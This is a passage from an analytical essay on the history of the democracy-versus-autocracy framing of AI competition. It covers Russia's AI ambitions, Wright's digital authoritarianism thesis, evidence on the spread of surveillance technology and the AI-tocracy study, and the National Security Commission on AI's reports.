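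The drafters' aim was more modest than Putin's talk in Yaroslavl. They hoped for Russia's "entry into the group of world leaders" and complained that a few leading participants in the world market were building barriers to keep others out. They also wanted "technological sovereignty", meaning that Russia should mostly use its own AI. They objected to foreign rivals' market power, not their forms of government. One passage does bear on state control within Russia, since it gives Russian public authorities and organisations priority access to shared data platforms, which would include video surveillance recordings.

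The clearest targets were for chips. Russia aimed to develop microprocessors by 2024 that matched foreign ones in speed and energy efficiency, and to sell them widely at home and abroad by 2030. It is still far from that goal. A December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, reported that Russian chip makers hoped to produce 28-nanometre chips in domestic factories by 2030, while American companies were already moving to 2 nanometres (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). Imports of the processors needed for AI had fallen 84% from their pre-war level. Stanford University's index of national AI strength ranked Russia 28th out of 36 countries, and the best Russian model came 25th on a Russian-language site where users compare models. German Gref, who runs the state bank Sberbank and much of Russia's AI effort, said that most of the country's industries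 were "millions of light years away from AI".

Sanctions and the flight of programmers after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine account for much of this, but not all. Nocetti (2020), in *The Outsider*, a study for the French think tank Ifri, had already listed too little investment, political pressure on private companies, dependence on foreign technology and a brain drain.

In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, the economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) blames Russia's political system for its failure in AI. He argues that innovators threaten old elites, so a country where a small circle holds all the power will fail to protect property and will stagnate. If he is right, the half of the affinity claim that says autocracies are better placed to build AI is wrong. But his rule is too broad, because he names DeepSeek, a company from one-party China, in the same article as one of the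 forces changing the world economy. Russia's failure shows only that autocracy doesn't guarantee success in AI.

Russia has done much better on the battlefield. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study from a Washington think tank, finds that Russian developers adapt models that American, French and Chinese companies have released for anyone to use, rather than competing to build the most advanced ones. Yet Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured V2Us found enough computing power for the drone to choose its own targets, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control it. More than half of the AI-related components recovered from Russian drones and other unmanned systems came from companies headquartered in the United States.

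CSIS attributes this to jamming and heavy losses, which pushed the Russians towards machines that could work without a radio link. Any army under the same pressure would have a reason to do the same, so this doesn't necessarily support Work's 2015 hypothesis that authoritarian armies would prefer full automation. Many of the designs came from civilian engineers and volunteers working in garages. The state began to finance them once their drones had proved effective, which showed much more trust in individual initiative than Work had expected from Moscow.

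### Intent or rhetoric

Putin probably meant what he told teenagers in Yaroslavl about AI, since he later repeated it to adults. At a policy meeting in a Moscow programming school on 30 May 2019, he said that if someone could have a monopoly in AI, the consequences were clear and "they will rule the world", according to TASS's *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*. He also called the struggle for technological leadership a field of global competition and tied AI to Russia's defence. Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* (2019) interpreted this as a restatement of his belief that a big enough lead would bring any government unprecedented power. Russia's AI strategy followed in October, and in November, TASS reported, he told a conference that Russia should become one of the global leaders. His remarks in Yaroslavl had also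 described a war fought with drones, and Russia has since built drones.

But the occasion may also explain the remark. A president at a careers fair has good reason to tell pupils that the subject in front of them will decide the fate of the world. Putin was also about to run for re-election, after a spring in which thousands of Russians, many of them young, had protested against corruption. Alexander Baunov, an analyst at the Carnegie Moscow Center, told Sherwin before the lesson that the event was without doubt part of the campaign. Nocetti calls the remark hyperbole.

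Russia's planned spending also suggests that the remark was rhetoric. At the 2019 meeting, Putin and his ministers talked of spending up to $1.4 billion on AI over several years. Robert Work had expected the Pentagon to spend roughly ten times as much on testing the third offset in a single annual budget. Putin's public statements about Russian AI are not a reliable guide to its condition. RT's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026) reported that on 19 November 2026, after meeting Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he announced that Russia had a global advantage in the field.

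The remark is therefore decent evidence that Putin thought AI mattered to national power and wanted Russia to have more of it, but poor evidence that he planned to take the lead, let alone that Russia could. The 2019 version is a better guide to his thinking because he gave it in a discussion of policy and money. He was also more cautious then, saying that ruling the world would take a monopoly in AI rather than just the lead.

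Putin brought values into the subject later, at an AI conference in Moscow. According to the Associated Press, he complained that many systems trained on Western data carry Western ethics, standards of conduct and policies "to which we object". He called the dominance of such technology in Russia unacceptable. This comes close to the stakes claim, except that the West is the power whose way of life would spread through AI.

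## The "digital authoritarianism" thesis and its evidence, 2018–2019

Nicholas Wright described AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order*, which Foreign Affairs published on 10 July 2018. Neither China's 2017 plan nor Putin's remark had described it that way. Wright wrote that liberal democracy's struggle with "digital authoritarianism" would define the 21st century, much as its struggle with fascism and communism had defined the 20th. He was a British neurologist who had moved into strategy. The biography in Wright (2020) lists hospital work in Oxford, a position in the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, and projects for the British government and the Pentagon.

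### Wright's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. AI makes it cheap to watch a whole population and to predict who will cause trouble.
2. Rulers with that power can let people grow rich without letting them be free.
3. Autocracies therefore have a plausible alternative to liberal democracy for the first time since the Cold War.
4. The two systems will compete, especially over countries that are neither solidly democratic nor solidly authoritarian.

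Wright started from online advertising, where Amazon and Google use data from the accounts and devices they can see to predict what people want. He argued that a government could combine this data with tax returns, medical and criminal records, bank statements, genetic tests and street cameras, and train an AI on all of it. People who knew this would censor themselves, as East Germans did under the Stasi, the secret police. Many would also imitate a model citizen, down to how long their eyes rested on parts of a phone screen. Wright cited psychological research to argue that people who play a role for long enough come to believe in it.

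Wright wrote that predicting dissent is technically no different from predicting disease in people who seem healthy. But when a disease is rare, most positive results are false. Suppose one person in 10,000 is planning a protest and the system classifies 99% of people correctly. In a city of 10 million, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 planners, along with about 100,000 people who had planned nothing. A police force willing to frighten 100,000 innocent people may accept that, so the objection weakens his point about prediction more than his point about fear. Fear also makes prediction harder, because the more people imitate model citizens, the less their behaviour reveals.

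Wright gave the least support for his claim that a state could control its citizens and still grow rich. He said most theorists had believed that repression always ended in economic stagnation. He argued that selective censorship would now let commercial information flow while blocking political discussion, and he offered the Great Firewall, China's internet filtering system, as an early demonstration. He also argued that AI would improve central planning, but he relied on the opinion of Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, and gave no example of an economy that had improved this way.

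Wright argued that the model only had to look plausible for long enough that governments stopped feeling any pressure to liberalise, and he did not promise that it would work. He pointed out that communism and fascism collapsed only after thorough attempts to put them into practice. This is sensible, but it makes the thesis hard to refute, since the ideological contest would take place whether or not the technology worked.

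He quoted the 2017 plan's passage on group psychology as evidence that China wanted such a system, and cited an internal security budget of at least $196 billion as evidence that it could pay for one. To show that China was exporting the model, he cited news reports that Thailand and Vietnam had adopted the Great Firewall approach, that Chinese experts had helped censors in Sri Lanka, and that Ethiopia, Iran, Russia, Zambia and Zimbabwe had received surveillance or censorship equipment. His only export example that clearly involved AI was the Chinese company Yitu's sale of wearable face-recognition cameras to the Malaysian police.

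Wright advised democracies to start at home by strictly limiting surveillance, breaking up the technology giants and banning most government use of combined personal data. They should then give infrastructure aid to undecided states and use the resulting access to keep those governments from combining their citizens' records. Finally, they should "push back against the digital authoritarian heartland" while taking care to avoid a spiral of retaliation.

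He was fairly hopeful about the outcome. In the early 2000s Congress had defunded Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to combine medical, financial and other records, after the press and civil liberties groups objected. He also thought a dystopian rival might get voters interested in data policy, which most of them find boring.

Wright's article makes both halves of the affinity claim and ties them to the stakes claim. His call for action by "Western countries" is a loose version of the coalition claim. But he hardly needed the race claim, because a government can watch its citizens without having the best AI, so an American lead in the technology would not remove the threat he described.

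### The Joint Staff volume

The thesis reached the Pentagon within months. In an October talk, summarised in NSI's *How Artificial Intelligence Will Reshape the Global Order* (2018), Wright presented the article's argument and urged the United States to stay active in setting internet standards. NSI is a research company that works with the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. A branch of the Joint Staff then sponsored an essay collection on the subject, edited by Wright.

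The collection first appeared in 2018, the year Esplin Odell (2018) gives for one of its chapters. Air University Press published it as a book, *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order*, in October 2019 (Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, 2019). An intermediate version, the white paper by Lewis, Libicki and colleagues (2019), includes a disclaimer that it does not represent official US policy. The essays are therefore evidence of what defence planners were reading rather than what they had decided.

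Alexus Grynkewich, an Air Force general on the Joint Staff, wrote the American preface. He told planners that AI might help create "a plausible competitor to liberal democracy" and that China was already building the core components. He wrote that the competition for influence among political systems would probably be a defining feature of the century and warned, "We must not be caught by surprise." Robert Work had used a country's form of government to help explain how its army would use AI, whereas Grynkewich suggested that AI might change forms of government themselves.

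But Grynkewich also cautioned in the preface that AI surveillance still needed a great deal of human labour. He wrote that insecurity drives much Chinese and Russian decision-making, and that a more authoritarian China would not necessarily become more expansionist.

In the opening chapters, Wright sorted governments into three types and described a digital version of each.

| Type | Main example | Use of digital technology |
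|---|---|---|
| Digital authoritarian | China | Filters the internet, builds large databases on citizens and aims to predict dissent |
| Digital hybrid | Russia | Monitors communications, but relies more on propaganda and pressure than on wholesale censorship |
| Digital liberal democracy | United States | Permits surveillance for national security within legal limits, and resists combining citizens' records |

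All three use much the same equipment, and Wright saw the difference in their laws, their police powers and how far the state can combine private data with its own. He still thought AI suited the authoritarian type best, because surveillance depends on what he called perception, such as recognising faces, speech and patterns in large data sets. AI had improved most at these tasks after a leap in research around 2012.

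He also associated digital authoritarianism with a third retreat of democracy, which was still under way. Fascism had arisen during one earlier retreat and the bureaucratic military regimes of Latin America during another. By his own dates, however, democracy had stopped spreading by about 2006, several years before the leap in AI, so AI may have made the retreat worse but can't have started it.

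In one of the chapters on Russia, Jaclyn Kerr of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a government that managed opinion through vague laws, pressure on media owners, hired commentators and occasional prosecutions meant as warnings. When Moscow tried to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018, it temporarily cut off many other popular sites, but Telegram stayed accessible. Kerr expected other governments to find this model easier to copy than China's, which would mean that an autocrat can manage opinion with very little AI. In another chapter, Robert Morgus of New America saw few signs that Russia and China were working together to spread digital authoritarianism, and thought their companies probably competed for customers.

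The volume's recommendation to US policymakers has three parts, which follow the article's closely:

- Keep American democracy robust, guarding against capture by a few technology companies, a drift towards a surveillance state and rule by a military-industrial complex.
- Compete for influence in the "swing states" and in international institutions, together with allies.
- Push back against the digital authoritarian and hybrid heartlands, while managing the risk of spiralling fear and animosity.

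### Dissenting chapters

Wright had written in Foreign Affairs that China's social credit scheme would give every citizen a single grade for their conduct. Vice President Mike Pence went further in 2018, calling it "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life". Shazeda Ahmed, a Berkeley researcher who did fieldwork in China, argued in the same volume that this picture was mostly wrong. The system was a collection of blacklists, reward schemes and data-sharing agreements meant to get people to obey existing laws. There was no single score, and cameras were not constantly updating one.

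Ahmed studied "credit cities", where local governments and technology companies pool data to judge how trustworthy people and businesses are. These projects made little or no use of AI. In Suzhou, a city of 10.6 million, residents started with 100 "Osmanthus Points" and could reach 200 by giving blood, volunteering or winning awards. Appearing on a blacklist lowered the score, but the only apparent penalty for a low score was missing out on benefits. In Fuzhou, a good rating let people borrow an umbrella without a deposit.

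Chinese officials also complained of "information islands", created by departments that would not share their files. A new cybersecurity law made some even more reluctant, because they feared punishment if the data leaked. In one survey, 81% of mayors thought that full credit cities were about ten years away. Wright had assumed that the quantity and quality of government data would be excellent for training AI. Ahmed's findings cast doubt on that, at least for these cities. They provide little evidence about Xinjiang, the western region where, as Wright noted, the authorities used surveillance to control the Muslim Uighur population and sent many people to re-education centres.

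James Lewis of CSIS doubted that other countries would adopt the Chinese model. He argued that Beijing's coercion had alienated its neighbours, and that surveillance might attract some governments but not their citizens. Surveillance worked in China, he said, because the party also had powerful institutions of social control, which it couldn't export along with the cameras. Lewis also disputed the economic step in Wright's argument. He compared AI-assisted planning to Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, with better tools, and predicted that China's innovation would slow as the state took more control.

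He also thought people made too much of Putin's remark. In his view, the country that best exploited digital technology would be richer and perhaps more powerful, but AI would not rescue the Russian economy.

Rachel Esplin Odell of MIT questioned the claim about the stakes. She attributed the Chinese Communist Party's authoritarianism to anxiety about holding on to power while it reformed the economy. She argued that Western observers were wrong to assume that a government that represses people at home must want to overturn the international order, and that much of China's foreign policy supported the status quo for the sake of economic growth.

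Chris Demchak of the US Naval War College was more alarmed than Wright. She thought that China had the advantage in scale, foreknowledge of its adversaries and strategic coherence, and that democracies led only in speed. She predicted that democracies would become a minority in the world, and wanted their armed forces to work as part of a community of democratic states. With her chapter included, the Pentagon-sponsored book contains all four claims of the framing, although few of its contributors would have accepted all four.

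### From magazines to Congress

The idea also reached a wider public in 2018. Axios' *Orwellian surveillance is changing us, and it's powered by AI* covered Wright's article a week after it came out, adding that similar technology was available in the West. That autumn the historian Yuval Noah Harari published *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* in The Atlantic. He argued that trying to process all their information in one place had handicapped 20th-century dictatorships, and that AI could turn this into an advantage because it learns better from concentrated data. This supplied a mechanism for the economic step in Wright's argument, which Wright had explained only briefly. The mechanism depends on a dictatorship having its data in one place, but the departments Ahmed studied would not share theirs with each other.

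Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom around the world, subtitled its 2018 internet report *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism*. The report discussed Chinese surveillance technology in 18 countries. In *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, a January 2019 essay in the Journal of Democracy, Steven Feldstein wrote that China was driving the spread of AI to authoritarian and illiberal regimes.

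The phrase reached Congress in May 2019, when the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on "China's Digital Authoritarianism". *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) quotes the committee's leaders from both parties. Adam Schiff, the Democratic chairman, said China's surveillance exports gave countries the tools to "emulate Beijing's model of social and political control". Devin Nunes, the senior Republican, also warned about China's export of "invasive surveillance measures". But a government can own such tools without emulating Beijing, and at that point almost nobody had counted the governments that owned them.

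### Which governments use AI surveillance

In September 2019, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019) reported that at least 75 of the 176 countries it covered had facial recognition, data-driven policing, or "smart city" or "safe city" platforms, which connect sensors and cameras to a command centre. One full-time researcher and some volunteers gathered the data from news articles, company documents and other public sources.

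| Type of government | Share using AI surveillance |
|---|---|
| Advanced democracies | 51% |
| Electoral and illiberal democracies | 41% |
| Electoral and competitive autocracies | 41% |
| Closed autocracies | 37% |

Feldstein concluded that "regime type is a poor predictor" of which countries adopt the technology. Military spending predicted adoption better, since 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders had the technology. Countries with large defence budgets tend to have money and technical skill, and to face specific threats.

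Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. American companies supplied 32. Japan's NEC, the largest non-Chinese supplier, reached 14. Feldstein still thought China was a major driver of the spread, but he had changed his account of where the technology went since January, now writing that China exported to liberal democracies as much as it targeted authoritarian markets, and that Western firms sold to repressive governments. Saudi Arabia bought safe cities from Huawei, mass surveillance systems from Britain's BAE and face-recognition cameras from NEC. In Thailand, an interior ministry official told the researchers that "China hasn't offered any AI", and a local expert said that Phuket's smart city amounted to free Wi-Fi for tourists.

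The percentages are easy to misuse because the index records only whether a country has a system, so a democracy with a few smart cameras counts the same as China. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that this comparison missed how much more heavily China used the technology. Feldstein corrected some parts of the index after hearing from IPVM. He had already said that it did not separate lawful surveillance from abuse, and that autocracies were more likely to abuse the tools. The second claim is reasonable, but it comes from other evidence about those governments, not from the index.

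By his next count, in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022), the number of countries with AI surveillance had risen to 97, including 52 democracies. Of the 67 swing states, which he defined as weak democracies and hybrid regimes, 44 had it.

Greitens, a political scientist, asked why governments buy from China in particular. Her team used corporate, government and press reports in four languages to find countries whose police had adopted Chinese surveillance platforms. She set a higher bar than the purchase of a few cameras: the system had to bring together data from many sources for a command centre. Between 2008 and 2019 at least 80 countries had adopted one. (Huawei claimed more than 100 for its safe cities alone, but it had a product to sell.)

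Both supply and demand influenced which countries adopted Chinese surveillance platforms. Countries of strategic importance to Beijing were more likely to adopt one, and so were countries with high crime rates. The level of democracy made relatively little difference, and the buyers included France and Germany as well as Laos and Saudi Arabia. Philippine officials had a reason to buy that was unrelated to ideology. An agreement signed during Xi Jinping's visit in 2018 called for 12,000 cameras and a 15% reduction in crime, and a Chinese state bank lent about 94% of the money.

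These counts refute the idea that only autocrats want AI surveillance. They do not refute the affinity claim, because the same camera may help a dictator far more than it helps a mayor. To test that, researchers have to find out what the technology does once a government has it. Here people often merge three findings:

- AI helps autocrats repress.
- Repression helps firms innovate.
- Exports of the technology change the buyer's regime.

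There is good evidence from China for the findings on repression and innovation. The evidence on exports is much weaker.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful test is by four economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*. They collected reports of 9,267 protests, demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other public security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. Their first question was whether local police buy more of the technology after unrest. The basic equation is:

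AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = β·Unrestᵢₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here *i* is a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, and *t* is a quarter of a year. α accounts for changes that affect the whole country in a given quarter, and γ for lasting differences between prefectures. X is local conditions such as income, population and government revenue, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The estimate of β was about 0.20, meaning that when unrest rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

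That alone would not show cause and effect, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. The economists therefore used storms, rain and other weather, which affect whether people gather in the street on a particular day but give the police no obvious reason to buy software three months later. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. When the economists used only the unrest that these factors predicted, the estimated effect was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38.

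They used the weather again to test whether the purchases worked. Weather that usually brings people out produced less unrest in prefectures where the police already had more facial-recognition capacity. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems themselves were responsible. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Agencies with more AI later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs, as one would expect if the software was replacing some street work.

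This evidence strongly supports the first half of the affinity claim, but it covers only one technology in one country that already had a large and experienced police apparatus. The measure of unrest depends on news coverage, although the economists found similar levels in data from Radio Free Asia. They also caution that AI is not the main reason for China's political stability.

### Police contracts and new software

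The same study contains the best evidence that repression can help companies innovate. Beraja and colleagues followed firms after their first "politically motivated" contract, meaning a public security contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later these firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and some of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms were also three times as likely to begin exporting, and rival companies without contracts did not appear to suffer.

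A police contract gives a company data as well as money. One contract the economists describe, from Heilongjiang in north-east China, required a system covering at least 30 million people. A company can learn from that many faces and use what it learns in products for shops.

The result counts against Lewis's expectation that more state intervention would slow Chinese innovation, at least in facial recognition. It is weaker support for the claim that autocracies are better placed to build AI. The economists counted new software releases, which they describe as generally small inventions. They had no democracy for comparison, and they point out that American military research also produced commercial technology, including the internet. Contracts that followed unrest increased commercial software releases at least as much as police contracts in quiet places did. Government money and data may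 therefore explain most of the benefit, and a democracy can supply those too, though perhaps not data on the scale of 30 million faces.

### What exports do to the buyer

Schiff's 2019 warning was about what happens abroad, where little evidence supports the affinity claim. Greitens wrote in 2020 that rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese systems outside China was "thin to nonexistent", and Feldstein was still quoting that sentence two years later.

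Feldstein's 2019 paper cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. The technicians intercepted encrypted messages and tracked phones, methods that do not depend on AI. Uganda later agreed to buy a $126 million facial-recognition system from Huawei. The case shows that a Chinese supplier can help a government repress people, but the government was already trying to do so.

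The most recent statistical study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), finds that China exports far more surveillance AI than other countries do. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import it, and to get it from China, especially after unrest at home. In an earlier version, the researchers did not find this pattern in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced technologies from China, so a general preference for Chinese goods does not fully explain it.

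Democracies may use the technology as widely as autocracies but import less of it from China. That would reconcile the economists' finding with those of Feldstein and Greitens, who found that the type of government made little difference. The economists looked at trade, whereas Feldstein counted any country with AI surveillance, including countries that make their own. Greitens counted any country that had adopted a platform, so a single safe city was enough to put France on her list.

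The economists also found that the imports "coincide with" a decline in the quality of the buyer's institutions. This result matters most for the stakes claim, but it is only a correlation. A president who intends to jail the opposition has reason both to weaken the courts and to order cameras, and would probably weaken the courts even without the cameras. Unrest could also prompt both. The economists write only that China "may be" exporting its surveillance state. When three of them, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, described the work in an opinion article, a New Zealand website introduced it with the claim that the exports "are eroding democratic institutions".

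Some of the systems also seem to do very little. In his 2022 paper, Feldstein reported that Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, after which total crime in the surrounding province, Punjab, rose or stayed flat for several years. People he interviewed in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater". But crime figures are a poor measure of repression, and ineffective cameras can still frighten protesters. To settle the question, researchers would need an equivalent of the Chinese weather data for other countries, something that led some governments and not others to buy the technology but was unrelated to their plans for the opposition.

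## The National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had no evidence of that kind when it included the contest between political systems in an official report. Congress created the commission in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, to consider "the methods and means necessary to advance the development" of AI for American security. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) summarises the assigned topics, which included competitiveness, research funding, the workforce, data standards, international cooperation, ethics and the risks of military use. Forms of government are not on the list, and the members introduced that subject themselves over about two years.

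### The fifteen members

Six congressional committees each chose two members. Defense Secretary James Mattis chose another two and Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross chose one, according to the list NSCAI published with its final report.

| Member | Position | Nominated by |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organisation | Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services |
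| Robert Work (vice chair) | Former deputy secretary of defense | Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services |
| Safra Catz | Oracle | Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence |
| Steve Chien | Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence |
| Mignon Clyburn | MLC Strategies | Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce |
| Chris Darby | In-Q-Tel | Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence |
| Ken Ford | Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition | Senate Commerce Committee |
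| José-Marie Griffiths | Dakota State University | John Thune (R), Senate Commerce |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services |
| Andy Jassy | Amazon Web Services | Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce |
| Gilman Louie | Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm | Wilbur Ross |
| William Mark | SRI International | James Mattis |
| Jason Matheny | Georgetown University | Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence |
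| Katharina McFarland | National Academies' board on Army research | Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services |
| Andrew Moore | Google Cloud | James Mattis |

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle each had a senior executive on the commission. All four sell cloud computing, the rented processing power that much of AI runs on. Another member came from In-Q-Tel, which invests in start-ups for the CIA and other intelligence agencies. Matheny ran a Georgetown research centre funded by a donor concerned about catastrophic AI risk. No member came from a civil liberties group, and none specialised in authoritarian government. But Schiff and Nunes, who each picked a member, led the May 2019 House hearing on China's digital authoritarianism.

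### A presentation on Chinese technology

NSCAI's *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (2019), a slide deck from the same month as that hearing, is the earliest of the commission's papers to discuss China's political system at length. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, obtained it through a lawsuit. The cover calls it an "NSCAI Presentation", but it is unsigned and may have originated outside the commission. It is written in the first person ("I", "my predictions"), uses "go/" links of the kind Google employees use internally, and includes a concern about Indian customers who "never touch Google".

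Most of the slides are about business. They divide the life of a technology into creation, adoption and iteration, and describe the United States as still leading in creation. They attribute China's faster adoption to having few older systems to replace, an enormous market, and government help. Only the government help relates to the political system. The slides also cite India, a democracy, as a country that jumped straight from cash to mobile payments because few people had credit cards.

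The slides on surveillance present half of the affinity claim, namely that autocracies are better placed to build AI. Police contracts paid the fixed costs of developing face recognition, and companies could then cheaply adapt it for office doors and shop payments. The author called mass surveillance "a killer application for deep learning", the technique behind most recent AI. Beraja and colleagues later found evidence for much the same mechanism in Chinese police contracts. The author also expected China to lead in medical diagnosis, because its government could remove regulations and supply health data.

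The author was less alarmed than most of Washington about the other half of the claim, that AI strengthens autocratic rule. Like Shazeda Ahmed, the author rejected the Western picture of a single social credit score, and compared the court blacklist to New York's power to suspend the driving licences of people who owe more than $10,000 in tax. According to a separate slide, the system could become "draconian" only if the local pilots became a national system with real penalties, combined data, automated decisions and predictions of future conduct.

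The claim about the stakes appears on a single slide, which says that a clear Chinese lead in AI would widen China's influence among countries drawn to the "pragmatic authoritarianism" of China and Singapore. But the presentation does not propose a bloc of democracies. One slide argues for US-Chinese cooperation on matters such as fairness in machine learning, cyber warfare and autonomous weapons. It quotes Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union, complaining that there was no way to hold such talks about AI. Another slide warns that many well-funded, centrally planned projects have failed.

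### Strategic competition, November 2019

Six months later, the commissioners told Congress in their interim report: "We are in a strategic competition. AI will be at the center." Their race claim was that the country with the strongest economy would be best placed to lead the world, and that its economy would increasingly depend on AI. Their phrases came from existing Pentagon doctrine, and the report's chapter on the challenge opens with the return of great-power competition.

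The commissioners also made the affinity claim, first in a stronger form and then in a weaker one. In the opening letter, Schmidt and Work wrote that China had used AI "to advance an autocratic agenda" and to violate human rights, and that other authoritarian regimes would be quick to copy its example. Later, the commissioners wrote that face recognition could make people safer in societies with a strong commitment to civil liberties, but could also be an industrial tool of repression. In this version the technology's effect depends on the government that uses it, which is easier to defend than the idea that AI favours autocrats as such.

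The commissioners adopted seven principles, the last of which put American values, including the rule of law, at the core of any American use of AI. They called for global cooperation on AI but had not yet organised it around democracy. They also left open how much American researchers should work with Chinese researchers. They decided to focus on the narrow systems of the day instead of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across all intellectual tasks.

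Axios' *The unanswered questions in America's AI strategy* reported that agreement had been hard to reach on the most difficult questions, including whether to exclude some foreign students. William Carter of CSIS complained that politicians found it easy to bash China and were neglecting the money and rules that American AI needed.

### Michèle Flournoy's correction

The same Axios story has the clearest early statement of the framing at a commission event. At the commission's conference that week, Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defense and a co-founder of CNAS, said it had been a mistake to treat the competition with China as bilateral. She said it was really between "an authoritarian state that's trying to spread that model" and a coalition of like-minded democracies.

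Flournoy's correction to how the contest was described also changes which countries' capacities are compared. Ding's 2018 index put US AI capacity at about twice China's, and the gap is far larger if Japan, Britain, South Korea and the European Union count on the American side. The coalition claim therefore appeals to someone who cares only about power. It also gives France or South Korea a reason to join, which a contest for American primacy does not.

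Flournoy also made a claim about China's intentions. Chinese companies were selling surveillance systems abroad, but Greitens and Feldstein found that they sold to democracies as well and that their customers often wanted help with crime. The sales alone don't show that the Chinese government was trying to spread a form of rule. Flournoy gave no evidence in the remark that it was, though a short conference comment is hardly the place for it.

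In the same article, Marjory Blumenthal of RAND objected that the United States shouldn't think only about China, since smaller countries and armed groups could also do damage with cheap AI. Framing AI as a contest between two countries or between political systems largely leaves these actors out.

### The techno-democracies

At first, the commission's work on allies was mostly practical. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) covered hardware, 5G, and better cooperation among key allies and partners. That May, on the podcast Eye on AI (2020), Matheny described his group's proposals for a senior official to act as a point of contact for AI, a working group to help allied systems operate together, and AI war games. Allies have reasons to do all of this regardless of their form of government.

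Think tanks published a more political version that year. CSET, the Georgetown centre that Matheny had led, scored American allies and partners on their AI capability and their compatibility with the United States. It then proposed ten joint initiatives under a strategy that began with defence against digital authoritarianism. Its researchers argued that an appeal to shared values would also help with research and supply chains.

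In the autumn, Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, and Jared Cohen, who ran a Google unit and had written a book with Schmidt, gave the idea a name in their essay "Uniting the Techno-Democracies". The essay was discussed on 21 October at the launch of a longer plan, *Common Code* (CNAS, 2020). *Common Code* set out a framework for an alliance on technology policy among leading democracies (Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues, 2020). Martijn Rasser told the audience that no existing group of countries was equipped for the task. The plan had taken four months and involved German and Japanese research institutes as well as CNAS. A grant from Schmidt Futures made it possible, according to the transcript of the launch (CNAS, 2020).

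The commission published its own coalition proposal the same month. ASME's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) Releases 2020 Interim Report* summarised it as a call for the United States to lead "a coalition of democracies to advance the responsible use of AI". NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included an annex on a "coalition of coalitions", meaning that Washington would work through several groups at once. Schmidt and Work now described a competition that combined economic rivalry, great-power rivalry and "a fierce contest between authoritarianism and democracy".

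The dates are so close together that it is hard to say who borrowed from whom. Flournoy had spoken eleven months earlier, and CSET's study also appeared in 2020. The commission and CNAS both published in October, so each must have been drafting before the other had finished. A small number of people connect the proposals. Schmidt chaired the commission and his organisation funded the CNAS project, Cohen was Schmidt's co-author, and Matheny belonged to both CSET and the commission. Because of these ties, agreement among the proposals is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent opinions.

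### From the draft to the final report

NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) gave the subject its own heading in the introduction and tied the stakes of AI to "the enduring contest between authoritarian and democratic political systems and ideologies". It also said that AI was affecting the political order within states as well as among them. Robert Work had not gone that far in his speeches of 2015 and 2016.

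The final report of March 2021 kept this passage. The five elements of the "authoritarian challenge" in chapter 15 are also identical in the two versions. The differences are in prominence and detail:

- The draft's table of contents lists no letter from the chairs. The final version opens with one, which contains the sentence about a "values competition".
- In the draft, the coalition would consist of countries that use new technology according to democratic norms. In the final version, it would promote such norms in the design and development of technology too, and would coordinate investment as well as policy.
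- The coalition's joint efforts against censorship and illiberal surveillance moved from sixth to third in a list of seven tasks. The wording changed from "human rights and democracy" to "democracy, human rights, and the rule of law".

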